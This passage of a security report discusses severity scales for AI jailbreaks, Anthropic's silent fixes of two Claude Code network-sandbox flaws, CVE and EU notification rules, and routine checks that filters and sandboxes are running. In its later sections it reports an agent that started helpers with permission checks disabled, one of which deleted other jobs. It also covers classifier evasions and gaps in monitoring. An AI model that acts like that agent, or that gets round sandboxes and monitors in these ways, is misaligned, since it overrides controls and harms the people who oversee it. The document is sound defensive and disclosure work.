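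This is consistent with the rule against lowering a level, which stops reviewers from overriding a calculation. The Log4Shell ratings are separate calculations made at different times. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and a provider should score an unrepaired jailbreak again when circumstances change. The new level will usually be lower if better tools have become available elsewhere, and higher if the technique has been published.

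By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, every model it tested could do the same, so the capability gain would be zero or nearly zero and the bypass would probably be CJS-0. Someone who shared Moussouris's view that the behavior can't be fixed might see a reason to raise the level, because Anthropic's list includes the lack of a near-term repair. Moussouris herself probably wouldn't agree, since she doesn't think it was a jailbreak at all.

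Under this scale, a reviewer who wants a low rating can't reduce the final level but can score the capability gain at zero, since it is often debatable whether a weaker model "can do the same". This is a concern while developers grade reports about their own models. A bypass also scores lower on discoverability if its finder has kept it secret. That accurately reflects the immediate danger, but it may make a cautious finder's report look less urgent than a reckless finder's.

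Deciding what counts as an existing tool is harder. The draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable resources, and the June announcement added weaker AI models. If the term also covers competitors' models that anyone can jailbreak easily, one company's poor safeguards will lower the rating of a bypass at every other company. That would be realistic, because attackers choose the easiest model, but each company could then cite the others' models as a reason not to hurry its own fixes.

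### Comparison with CVSS and responses since July

The draft is inspired by CVSS, the severity scale for ordinary software flaws, and likewise gives people a common way to discuss severity. But CVSS rates the harm to the system that contains the flaw, while CJS rates what an attacker gains, usually against someone else's system. A CVSS base score also doesn't fall when other attacks become available. Log4Shell, for example, still has a CVSS score of 10, although a jailbreak that revealed it today would be CJS-0.

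Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but warns that CVSS became a poor guide once organizations used it alone to decide what to fix. CVSS scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether a particular company is exposed to it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced federal repair deadlines based on these scores with a method that accounts for such circumstances. CJS has a similar gap because none of its four criteria covers where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

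This objection matters more for the companies that build on a model than for its provider. Anthropic has to repair a filter that serves all its customers, so a general rating is useful to it. A customer deciding whether to switch off an agent until Anthropic repairs the filter needs to know what that agent can access, which only the customer can determine.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an independent body to maintain one, and considers OWASP's AIVSS project the most natural home. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have people among the founding members, so moving the scale there would dilute the developers' influence but not remove it.

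Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work. They also want ratings for other catastrophic risks. The existing axes would need some changes for biology. "Breadth", for instance, counts targets and types of cyberattack, but a biological jailbreak that helped with a single pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

In November, the idea spread beyond Anthropic's partners when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, which suggests that the largest developers broadly agree on what makes a jailbreak serious.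 The Forum's rating is still a proposal, and there is little public sign that companies are using either scale to rate real reports.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a competing scale, from 0 to 10, that a bug bounty program for AI models uses to rank jailbreaks. The score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak scores higher here if it works on many companies' models, whereas its CJS score may be lower if other models can give the same help. Each approach suits its purpose, since 0DIN rewards finders for techniques with wide effects and Anthropic wants to know what its own model adds to an attacker's options. But a report rated 8 on one scale and CJS-1 on the other would confuse the governments that Anthropic hopes to reassure.

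Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft sets no deadlines for the lower levels and doesn't link any level to government action. If the scale had existed in June, officials and Anthropic could have argued about one score, the capability gain, but the scale would not have included any guidance on how the government should respond to that score.

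### Hosted and downloadable filters

Anthropic runs Fable 5's classifiers on its own servers, so it could deploy the new one before any customer used the model again, and customers didn't have to install anything. A provider can also withdraw a hosted repair quickly if it blocks too much.

The disadvantage is that customers can't refuse the change. A company whose debugging work now triggers the filter can't go back to the old version while it adapts. It may not know the filter has changed, as with the LG Electronics customer who noticed that Microsoft's filter had started rating the same content differently.

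A downloadable filter is a classifier that developers run themselves, often as part of a guardrail library. When its maker trains a better version, every existing copy stays as it was. Each developer has to find out about the new version, install it and test it, and the testing takes more work than for an ordinary software update:

- The new classifier may produce different scores. A threshold of 0.7 that suited the old version may block too much or too little with the new one.
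- The developer may have trained the old version further on their own examples, and has to repeat that work.
- An update tool may not notice the old version if the developer downloaded the classifier separately as a file and not as a software package.

Developers therefore have good reasons to delay, and some will never update. An attacker can download both versions and look for requests that only the new one blocks. Those requests are likely to work against anyone who still runs the old one. Attackers can also test new bypasses on their own computers as often as they like, with no provider to notice the failed attempts or suspend their accounts.

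A new version may not fix a known bypass. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That test concerned safeguards trained into the model, not a separate filter, but a filter's developer can make the same mistake if it doesn't test new versions against old bypasses.

Developers and independent researchers can run the old and new versions of a downloadable filter on the same requests and measure the misses and false alarms. With Fable 5, they have to rely mainly on Anthropic's figure of over 99% and its statement that false alarms have become more common. A maker that publishes a repaired classifier should report misses and false alarms for both versions and recommend a new threshold, so that developers can judge whether the update's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for their own users.

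## How users learn that a protection did not work

Fixing a safety tool protects its users from then on, but an agent may already have sent a password or a customer's file to a stranger while the tool was broken. Users can investigate only if someone tells them which product failed, which protection it lost and for how long. Anthropic fixed two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox and published no advisory for Claude Code users for either.

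### Two flaws in one sandbox

The sandbox's network filter allows connections only to domains on the user's list. It is part of sandbox-runtime, an open-source library that Anthropic maintains and ships inside Claude Code. Both flaws were in the library, but they affected users with different settings.

The empty-list flaw, CVE-2025-66479, affected people who had permitted no domains because they wanted no network access. The sandbox treated the empty list as permission to connect anywhere. The wildcard flaw, which has no CVE, affected people who had permitted every address under a domain. It let code in the sandbox connect to servers outside that domain.

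Most of the dates below come from Aonan Guan, a security researcher who reported both flaws, and from Anthropic's response in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, 2025 | The sandbox becomes generally available with both flaws |
| November 18 | Ben Drucker raises the empty-list flaw on GitHub |
| November 21 | Guan reports the same flaw through HackerOne |
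| November 24 | Anthropic repairs the library in version 0.0.16 |
| November 26 | Claude Code 2.0.55 includes the repair |
| December 4 | Anthropic's advisory and the CVE record appear, for the library only |
| March 27, 2026 | A repair for the wildcard flaw appears in the library's public code |
| March 31 | Claude Code 2.1.88 includes that repair, according to Anthropic |
| April 3 | Guan reports the wildcard flaw, and Anthropic later closes the report as a duplicate |
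| May 20 | Guan publishes his findings |

The empty-list flaw lasted 37 days and the wildcard flaw about 162. Someone who heard about the November fix and updated the same day could still have had a faulty network sandbox for another four months.

The release notes entry for version 2.0.55 described a fix for "proxy DNS resolution being forced on by default". This sounds like a change to how the program looks up web addresses, and few readers would guess that a security boundary had been missing. Guan says the release notes did not mention the wildcard flaw.

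Anthropic replied that its own security team had found and fixed the wildcard flaw before Guan's report arrived. In *Even Claude agrees*, an article for The Register, Lyons (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that "anyone can view" the code change. Guan doesn't dispute the timeline. He objects that a user's own network restriction had failed and Anthropic had published no CVE, advisory or release note about it.

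Anthropic's reply is a good answer about who deserves a bounty, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't tell users about the flaw. If anything, the reply makes that silence harder to excuse, because Anthropic knew by March 27 at the latest and had almost eight weeks to tell users before Guan did.

The public code change also gives users little notice. To learn anything from it, a user would have to know that Claude Code contains this library, follow changes to the library's code, recognize one as a security fix, and work out which version of Claude Code included it. Even Guan and Anthropic disagree about which version that was. Guan says the flaw was present until version 2.1.90, while Anthropic says 2.1.88 fixed it. An advisory would normally have listed the affected versions. Without one, the cautious choice is to treat 2.1.88 and 2.1.89 as unsafe.

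Accounts also differ on who found the empty-list flaw. Lyons credits Guan with finding both flaws, as does OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary. SecurityWeek attributes the empty-list flaw to a different researcher, and Anthropic thanks Drucker in its advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025) reproduces. Most likely both men found it, since Guan says Drucker raised it three days before Guan reported it independently.

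Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack through either flaw. This is weaker evidence that no attack happened than it would be for a well-publicized flaw, because most people who could have found traces of an attack didn't know to look for them.

### Whether Claude Code needed its own CVE

Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code after the empty-list flaw. Anthropic refused, saying "the root cause is in the library". The CVE Program's rules support this refusal. Under rule 4.2.13, when several products are vulnerable because they share the same faulty code, a CNA may assign only one identifier, which the products share.

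Guan's counterexample was a severe flaw in React, a library for building web pages. React got one CVE, and Next.js, a popular framework built on it, got another. But the CVE list now marks the Next.js number as a rejected duplicate of React's. The example is better evidence for the other half of the complaint. The company behind Next.js published its own advisory, and Next.js developers learned from it that they had to update.

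Rule 4.1.11 describes roughly this arrangement. Updating a library inside a product does not count as a new vulnerability in the product, and an advisory for the product should cite the library's CVE. The rule doesn't require a product advisory, so Anthropic did not break it. But the rule makes little sense unless vendors sometimes publish product advisories, and Anthropic could have published one citing CVE-2025-66479 without needing a second CVE number.

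The existing record could also have named Claude Code, since a record may list several products. It could still be updated to list Claude Code 2.0.55 as a fixed version, and anyone who searched for Claude Code's vulnerabilities would then find the flaw.

So users had no notice of the empty-list flaw that named the product they used. Guan seems to have come to a similar view. In May, he told Lyons that vendors could reasonably differ on whether to issue CVEs, but that "the advisory is a must".

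His complaint about the wildcard flaw is stronger, because the library didn't get an identifier either. The CVE rules recommend publishing a flaw and assigning an identifier if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk. Users had a risk to assess even if, as Anthropic could argue, automatic updates left most of them with nothing to do. Anyone who had kept passwords within the sandbox's reach needed to decide whether to replace them. The exception for imperfect detection techniques doesn't apply, because the flaw was in enforcing an explicit list. The CVE rules also make no exception for flaws that a vendor finds itself.

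Anthropic has done better with other sandbox escapes. It has named Claude Code in advisories for them, including the later CVE-2026-55607, whose advisory GitLab reproduces. When those flaws began to appear, Anthropic relied on outside CNAs to assign its identifiers. According to GCVE, GitHub assigned the identifier for a Claude Code flaw in April 2026. Anthropic is now a CNA itself and could still assign an identifier to the wildcard flaw, because the rules set no time limit. GitLab's list for the library includes the empty-list flaw, as *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, but not the wildcard flaw.

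### Where a notice stops

A notice about a flaw in a library has to go through several groups before it reaches everyone the flaw affects. The library's maintainers tell the companies that build products with it, those companies tell their customers, and the customers may have to tell people whose data they hold. Each group knows something the others don't, and any of them can fail to pass the notice on.

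Update tools usually match flaws to software by package name. Snyk's *Protection Mechanism Failure Affecting @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime package, versions &lt;0.0.16* (2025) is an entry for one such package. A developer who had added sandbox-runtime to a project could get an alert. Someone who had only installed Claude Code probably would not, because the library came inside the program and was not on their project's list of packages. A tool that listed the programs on the computer would find Claude Code but would have no entry to match it with.

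A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. A company that had one for Claude Code could search it for sandbox-runtime. But the list has to include version numbers, and someone has to keep it current for a program that may change several times a week.

A low severity score can also keep users from getting an alert. INCIBE lists the empty-list flaw at 1.8 out of 10, and many companies set their tools to ignore anything rated low. A score for a general-purpose library may not reflect how a particular product uses it. In Claude Code, the sandbox restricts commands written by a model that may have read hostile instructions, often on a computer that holds a developer's passwords. Anthropic could have published its own assessment for Claude Code in a product advisory, much as Red Hat gave the LiteLLM flaw its own score.

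Vendors can now add such information through the CVE Program's Supplier Authorized Data Publisher system, introduced in April 2026. Siemens' *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS* describes the system, which lets a vendor add a section to the CVE record for a flaw in somebody else's component. If another company had built its own coding agent on sandbox-runtime, for example, it could add a note to CVE-2025-66479 listing the affected versions of its agent.

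This could fix much of the problem with bundled libraries, but it depends on vendors volunteering the information. According to minutes from the CVE Program's board, the pilot was open only to vendors that are CNAs, and the organizers planned to start with three to five. Many makers of AI agents are not CNAs. Update tools also have to read the added section, or the user will still get no alert. Anthropic maintains both the library and Claude Code, so having Claude Code listed in the main record would be simpler.

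A bank with 200 developers using Claude Code might have its security team read every advisory with "Claude Code" in the title. In December 2025, that team would have found nothing about the empty-list flaw. The release notes would not have helped, for the reason already given, and automatic updates would have removed the faulty version without anyone noticing.

If the notice had arrived, the bank would have had to find out which developers had turned the sandbox on with an empty list, and which passwords and files were on their computers. Anthropic couldn't have done this for it. The bank's team would have needed to know the exact setting, so a notice that read only "We improved network isolation" would have been useless, even with the right version number.

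The bank's customers don't need to know about the network sandbox, but they do need to know if their account details left the bank. The bank would tell them only if it found evidence of this, and it wouldn't look for evidence without a reason to suspect the sandbox. The notice about the empty-list flaw was not passed on from the library to the product, and there was no notice about the wildcard flaw, so no notice of either flaw would have reached the bank or its customers.

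### Notices about hosted services

A provider can repair a hosted service for everybody overnight, and customers may never learn that they were exposed the day before.

A provider can publish a CVE even when customers don't need to install a fix. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3, for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. The flaw could let an outsider obtain private information. Microsoft told customers that it had already fixed the flaw and that they didn't need to do anything. Aim Labs, the security team that found the flaw, said its attack also got past a Microsoft classifier meant to catch prompt injection. The CVE record lists Copilot but not the classifier, so it would not have alerted anyone who relied on the same classifier in another product.

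Customers could not repair the flaw themselves, but the published identifier gave them a name to search for and to quote when they wrote to Microsoft. It also gave the public a record that this type of attack had worked against a major product. The CVE tag for hosted-only products lets a security team separate these records from the updates it needs to install. A CVE Numbering Authority can't use the tag if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves.

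Microsoft's notice was weak because it left out the dates of the exposure. The one-sentence description in the CVE record gives the product and the type of harm, but a customer who wanted to know whether an outsider had read its email would also need to know when the exposure began and ended. Microsoft was right that customers had nothing to do for the repair, but a company with sensitive documents might still want to search its logs. Microsoft also said that the flaw had not affected any customers. Because it operates the service, it was in a much better position to know this than Anthropic is with a program that runs on users' own computers.

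A provider has even more reason to publish dates when the failed service is a content filter. Suppose a filter skipped all images for two weeks. The provider can't tell a school or a law firm that uses it what the consequences were, because they depend on what each customer did with the unfiltered output. If the provider published the dates, each customer could review its conversations from those two weeks.

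### The case for silent fixes

A silent fix is a repair of a security flaw that the vendor releases without an advisory or a clear note to users. The practice is also common outside AI. Anthropic opened its dashboard of flaws found in other people's software in May 2026 and counted 97 as patched. Of these, 88 had a CVE or a GitHub advisory and nine had neither, although some of the nine may have received one later. Anthropic notes on the dashboard that some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory.

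Vendors have legitimate reasons for keeping quiet about a flaw. Attackers can learn about it from an advisory while some users still run the old version. If most users update automatically, waiting a week to publish may protect the rest. A vendor may also fear that customers will start ignoring notices if they get too many, particularly now that AI tools find so many flaws. Writing an accurate notice also takes time that a small team could spend on the next repair.

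Some people argue that security fixes shouldn't be singled out at all. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote in 2008 that he considered security bugs to be normal bugs. Developers often can't tell which bugs an attacker could use. If they label some fixes as security fixes, users may install only those and miss an unlabeled one that matters just as much. On this view, users would be safer installing every update. But the kernel's developers became a CNA in 2024 and now assign identifiers to a large share of their fixes, since almost any bug in a kernel might affect security.

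These arguments mostly concern installing the repair and cover little of the period before it. A Claude Code user who installed every update would have been protected from April onward, but would not have learned from the updates that they needed to replace a password an attacker had copied in January.

The argument that secrecy protects users from attackers is particularly weak for open-source code, because attackers can read the repair. Anthropic's repair for the wildcard flaw was public four days before the version of Claude Code that Anthropic says contained the fix. Its silence kept the flaw from ordinary users, who were the least likely to read the code. A vendor with a closed product has a better case for secrecy, but only until most users have had time to update.

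The worry about sending too many notices is fair, so vendors should be selective. They don't need to notify users every time a guardrail library crashes on an unusual input. But a user who sets a network restriction has shown that it matters to them, and if it fails, the vendor should tell them in one clear paragraph.

Guan goes further and says that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users with no sandbox at least know that they have no boundary. This is doubtful as a general claim, since a faulty sandbox can still stop accidents and clumsy attacks, and one whose network filter fails may still protect files. The claim is more convincing for the empty-list flaw, which left the users who had asked for the most network protection with none. The harm also depends on what risks people took because they trusted the sandbox. The vendor can't undo those decisions,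 but it can give users the facts they need to review them.

### Legal duties to notify

The CVE rules bind only organizations that have agreed to follow them, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is a law that applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties, in Article 14, have applied since September 11, 2026, including to products already on the market.

Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, two kinds of event trigger these duties. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an attacker adding malicious code to a release. The manufacturer must report either one through a single EU platform, which sends the report to a national computer security response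 team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

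A vendor that learned of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday would have to send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the flaw or incident and any steps they can take to protect themselves. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If the manufacturer doesn't tell users in time, the national response team may do so.

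These duties would have changed little in the Claude Code case. Anthropic fixed both flaws before the duties took effect in September 2026. Article 14 also does not apply to a flaw that nobody has exploited, and there is no public evidence that anyone attacked users through either one. This limit is sensible for urgent reports, because the authorities could not handle every bug within 24 hours. But it lets a vendor comply with Article 14 and still repair a broken sandbox silently. A vendor whose product runs on customers' computers may also never see the evidence that would trigger the duty.

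The malicious LiteLLM release of October 21 fits Article 14 better because it came after the start date and an attacker had put harmful code into an official version. The duty would apply only if LiteLLM's maker counts as a manufacturer under the Act, which is likely if it offers the software as part of a business.

From December 11, 2027, once a security update is available, manufacturers will have to publish information about the vulnerability it fixed, including a description, the impact, the severity and what users should do. The information must also let users identify the affected product. An advisory that named only sandbox-runtime would probably not meet this requirement for Claude Code. The Act lets manufacturers delay publication in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the patch. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of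 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Manufacturers will also have to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the main components of each product, but they won't have to publish it. The bank in the earlier example might therefore still have to rely on Anthropic to check whether Claude Code contained a faulty library.

Open-source projects have lighter duties, which depend on who runs them:

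- Volunteers who publish a guardrail library without making a business of it are not manufacturers and have no duty to report.
- A company that sells a product containing the library is responsible for the whole product, including the code that the volunteers wrote.
- A foundation or similar body that gives a project sustained support may be an "open-source software steward". It has to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities to the extent that it takes part in development, but it can't be fined. Its duty to inform users covers only severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

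This is a fair way to treat volunteers, but it leaves companies further down the supply chain largely responsible for notifying users. If a volunteer project fixes a guardrail without announcing it, a company that sells a product containing that guardrail may not realize it has something to report.

The Act covers a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A content filter that a coding program has to contact might qualify. A filter sold purely as a cloud service falls mainly under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which requires many cloud providers to report significant incidents and, where appropriate, to tell their customers about them.

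Like the CVE rules, these laws don't fit evasions well. The Cyber Resilience Act defines active exploitation as happening without the system owner's permission, so that definition wouldn't cover someone who gets harmful instructions from a model on their own computer, however dangerous the instructions are.

The company that deploys a tool may also have duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that becomes aware of a personal data breach must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. It must also tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, so the bank could have to write to its customers if an agent leaked their details. But these duties apply only once the company is aware of a breach, and a faulty sandbox alone doesn't trigger them. If the vendor doesn't publish a notice, the bank may never learn of the breach,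 and its customers would then not be told even though every company involved had obeyed the law.

### What a notice should say about the past

Most advisories are about what to do next, such as which version to install. A user whose protection has failed also needs to know about the time before the update. For the empty-list flaw, a notice could have begun like this:

> Between October 20 and November 26, 2025, Claude Code's network sandbox failed for some users, letting sandboxed commands connect to any server. You are affected if you used a version before 2.0.55 with the sandbox on and no permitted domains. If so, it's a good idea to check your network logs for connections you don't recognize and replace any passwords or keys that those commands could read.

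That notice is under 70 words, and nobody could use it to attack a current version. It gives dates as well as versions because people whose software updates itself rarely know which version they had last October. If the exposure was short, the dates should include a time zone, which would have prevented the confusion over the malicious Guardrails AI release. The notice also describes the affected setting so that users can check it against their own and tell whether the rest applies to them.

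Anthropic would have had to add some facts only it could supply, such as whether the sandbox's limits on files still worked. OpenAI included this kind of detail in its September 2025 advisory for Codex. Anthropic should also have said whether it had looked for attacks, and how. "We have no evidence of exploitation" is reassuring when a provider has searched complete logs of its own servers, but when the program runs on somebody else's computer, it may only mean that the maker had no way to see an attack.

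It is harder to determine when a content filter began to fail, because an evasion may have worked since the filter's first day. If the provider has kept old requests and its privacy terms allow it, it can run them through the repaired filter and tell each customer which ones the filter would now block. Otherwise, it can at least tell customers which type of content the filter missed and when it deployed the repair.

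A notice about past exposure quickly becomes less useful because companies delete their logs. Suppose a company keeps network logs for 90 days and was exposed to the wildcard flaw for all 162 days. If Anthropic had published a notice with the fix on March 31, the company could have checked the last 90 days of its exposure. Guan's article came out 50 days later, when the logs would have covered only 40 of the 162 days.

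## Checking that a protection is running

A company that deploys a safety tool can find some of its failures without waiting for an advisory. It can learn what the tool does when a check can't run, send the tool test requests, and track how often the tool blocks something. These methods are good at revealing that a control is off, but they are poor at finding a flaw that appears only when an attacker looks for it.

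### When a check can't run

If a filter crashes or takes too long, the application either continues without it ("failing open") or refuses the request ("failing closed").

Microsoft's Azure filter fails open, so if it doesn't run, the response still arrives, with an error entry as the only sign. Microsoft recommends checking each response for that entry. When the filter runs, the results can list each category of harm, its severity and whether the filter blocked the content. Checking only for an error would miss a response with no filtering result at all. Developers can make their application fail closed by showing an answer only if it comes with a completed filtering result.

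When Google's filtering service, Model Armor, can't screen a request, the request may go through unscreened or fail. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor isn't available in the region that handles the request, but the request fails if the region lacks only the customer's saved filter settings. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that the platform can also skip screening when it can't reach Model Armor or encounters certain internal errors. An unblocked answer therefore doesn't prove that screening took place. Developers have to turn on Google's logging service to see the screening results.

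LiteLLM can also send requests to Model Armor, and this integration fails closed by default. LiteLLM blocks a request if Model Armor returns an error while scanning an attachment or if a document exceeds Model Armor's 4 MB limit. A developer can change one setting to let such attachments through unscanned. The same Google filter can fail open in one product and closed in another, so a company needs to check how it behaves along the whole route a request takes.

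Streaming makes failing closed harder, because users see the answer while the model is still writing it. By default, Amazon Bedrock holds back each part of the answer until its guardrails have scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Developers can choose a faster mode that sends the text first, but a user may read something harmful before the scan finishes. Unsafe content may also appear briefly before Kong's gateway cuts off the answer, according to its documentation, *AI GCP Model Armor*.

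Suppose an application handles 10,000 requests a day and its filter can't run on 0.1% of them. Failing open produces ten unchecked answers a day, and failing closed produces ten error messages. A shop might accept the unchecked answers from a chatbot that only discusses shoes. It shouldn't accept them from an agent that can issue refunds, particularly if an attacker could cause the errors.

### Four routine checks

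The simplest check is to list every safety tool in use, with its version, settings and the libraries inside it. The list includes libraries because an advisory may name only the library and not the tool that contains it, as with sandbox-runtime in Claude Code.

The inventory should also list the traffic that each tool doesn't check. Google's direct integration of Model Armor with Gemini doesn't screen prompts or responses that contain documents or images, according to Google Cloud. Microsoft doesn't apply its filter to audio models such as Whisper, and its check for malicious instructions hidden in documents works only if the developer marks where the documents are. LiteLLM's Model Armor guardrail doesn't run by default, even after a developer sets it up.

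Documented settings may differ from those in use, especially with agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with permission checks disabled. The inventory should therefore come from the running system where possible.

A company can also send a harmless request that the tool must always block. For a content filter, it can add a made-up phrase to the list of blocked terms and send that phrase every day. This tests whether the filter receives the request and acts on a match, but it doesn't test the classifiers. To test those, the company needs a fixed set of mild examples that the filter has blocked before. If the company also records the severity ratings, it can notice a change like the one the LG Electronics customer reported, though it still won't know the cause.

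To test a sandbox with no permitted domains, the company runs a command that tries to contact a server it owns. The command must fail inside the sandbox and succeed outside it. Without the outside check, a broken internet connection would look like a working sandbox.

The test has to follow the same path as real traffic. Chooi (2023), in *Why content filtering for chinese not working for OpenAI chat api*, reported that Azure's filter caught a harmful message on Microsoft's test page but rated the same message safe when it was sent through the API. Klymok (2025) tried to trigger every category of an Azure filter by both routes, and the filter never blocked anything. Both users may have had the wrong settings, but their tests showed that they lacked the protection they expected. A test should also check what the end user receives, because a detector can work while the application does not act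 on its result, as in the NeMo Guardrails case.

A company can also set an alert for when the number of blocks falls to zero. The more traffic an application has, the sooner the alert can reliably detect a failure. Suppose the application with 10,000 requests a day normally blocks 0.5% of them, or 50, spread evenly over the day. An hour without a block would happen by chance about one time in eight, so an hourly alert would cause roughly three false alarms a day. An alert that checked four-hour periods would cause one about every two years. An application with only 200 requests a day would average one block a day, so the company would need about a week without blocks to be confident that something was wrong.

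The alert can miss a partial failure. If images made up 10% of the traffic and the filter stopped checking them, blocks might fall from 50 a day to 45, which is well within normal variation. Counting blocks separately for each kind of traffic would reveal the drop.

The company should repeat its tests after every update to the tool, the model or the application. The tests should include bypasses that the vendor has already fixed, because an update can bring an old flaw back. The provider of a hosted filter may change it without notice, so the company needs to test it daily instead of waiting for a new version number.

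### What the checks can and can't catch

Suppose that every morning a company sets its sandbox to permit no domains and checks that it blocks a connection. If the sandbox stops blocking connections at a random time, the company finds out after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. This test would have exposed Claude Code's empty-list flaw, which lasted 37 days, on the first day. It would have missed the wildcard flaw, which affected a different setting. It would also miss any flaw that appears only with specially crafted input, however often the company ran it, because the sandbox would still block the ordinary test connection.

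A filter may fail to run only intermittently. If it fails on 1% of requests, a single daily test will take 100 days on average to hit a failure. Checking the filtering result on every response in the 10,000-request application would find about 100 failures on the first day. This check takes almost no extra work where the provider reports such errors, so it is probably the best one for hosted filters.

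Each check suits some of the four kinds of failure better than others:

| Check | Tool gives an attacker a way in | Implementation flaw | Evasion | Control not applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Only after someone publishes the flaw | Only after someone publishes the flaw | No | Yes, if it shows traffic that no tool checks |
| Daily test request | No | If ordinary input triggers it | No | Yes, on the path tested |
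| Filtering result on every response | No | If the flaw causes an error or a missing result | No | Yes, if the provider reports it |
| Alert on zero blocks | No | If it stops nearly all blocks | No | Yes, if the control is off for most traffic |
| Tests after updates | No | If a test triggers it | Only known evasions | Yes, on the paths tested |

These checks do not find new evasions or undiscovered coding errors that let an attacker run code through a guardrail library. To find new evasions, a company has to pay people to look for them or rely on the provider and outside researchers. It still needs advisories for the coding errors.

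Reading a sample of logs can find things that no fixed test covers, but small samples miss rare events. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use covers only 0.2% of some traffic, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). At that rate, an agent would have to take about 350 harmful actions before the monitor had an even chance of examining at least one.

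### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Providers can also fail to notice that a control is off. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate and test its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a weapon.

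The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that a gap this long, in a control that also turned off its own logging, is serious whatever the outcome.

An alert for zero blocks might have exposed the gap early. Anthropic later searched the old conversations using another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk, an average of three or four a day. Many came from people testing a model with harmful requests, so a week without a block should have looked strange. The classifiers might have flagged different conversations than Sonnet 5 did, and the tests may have come in bursts, but neither easily explains eleven months without a block. The alert would have had to count this traffic separately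 and treat missing data as a warning. Anthropic was unlikely to do that for platforms it had not considered as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

Anthropic disclosed two similar failures in the same report. In the first, filters meant to keep certain transcripts about deceptive AI out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. In the second, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers. Because of old instructions, the agent started helpers that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned about the helpers from the deletions.

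Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have had no such gaps, not looked for them, or kept quiet about them.

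### After learning that a control was off

The company should first restore the control, or stop the application if it can't, and suspend any automatic deletion of logs. It should then establish when the exposure began and ended, which is much easier with regular tests. If a test passed at 9 a.m. on Monday and failed at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the company repaired the control at noon, the exposure lasted at most 27 hours. The application with 10,000 requests a day would have handled about 11,250 requests in that time, and the filter would normally have blocked around 56 of them. One person could read those in an afternoon, but after eleven months there would be more than 16,000 to read.

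The company can find those requests by running its stored traffic through the repaired filter. It needs its own logs because Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for content filtering. Logs of customers' conversations are a privacy risk, so a company might keep the full text for a few weeks and the filtering results for longer. For a sandbox, the useful records are the company's firewall or network logs, which the sandbox can't switch off.

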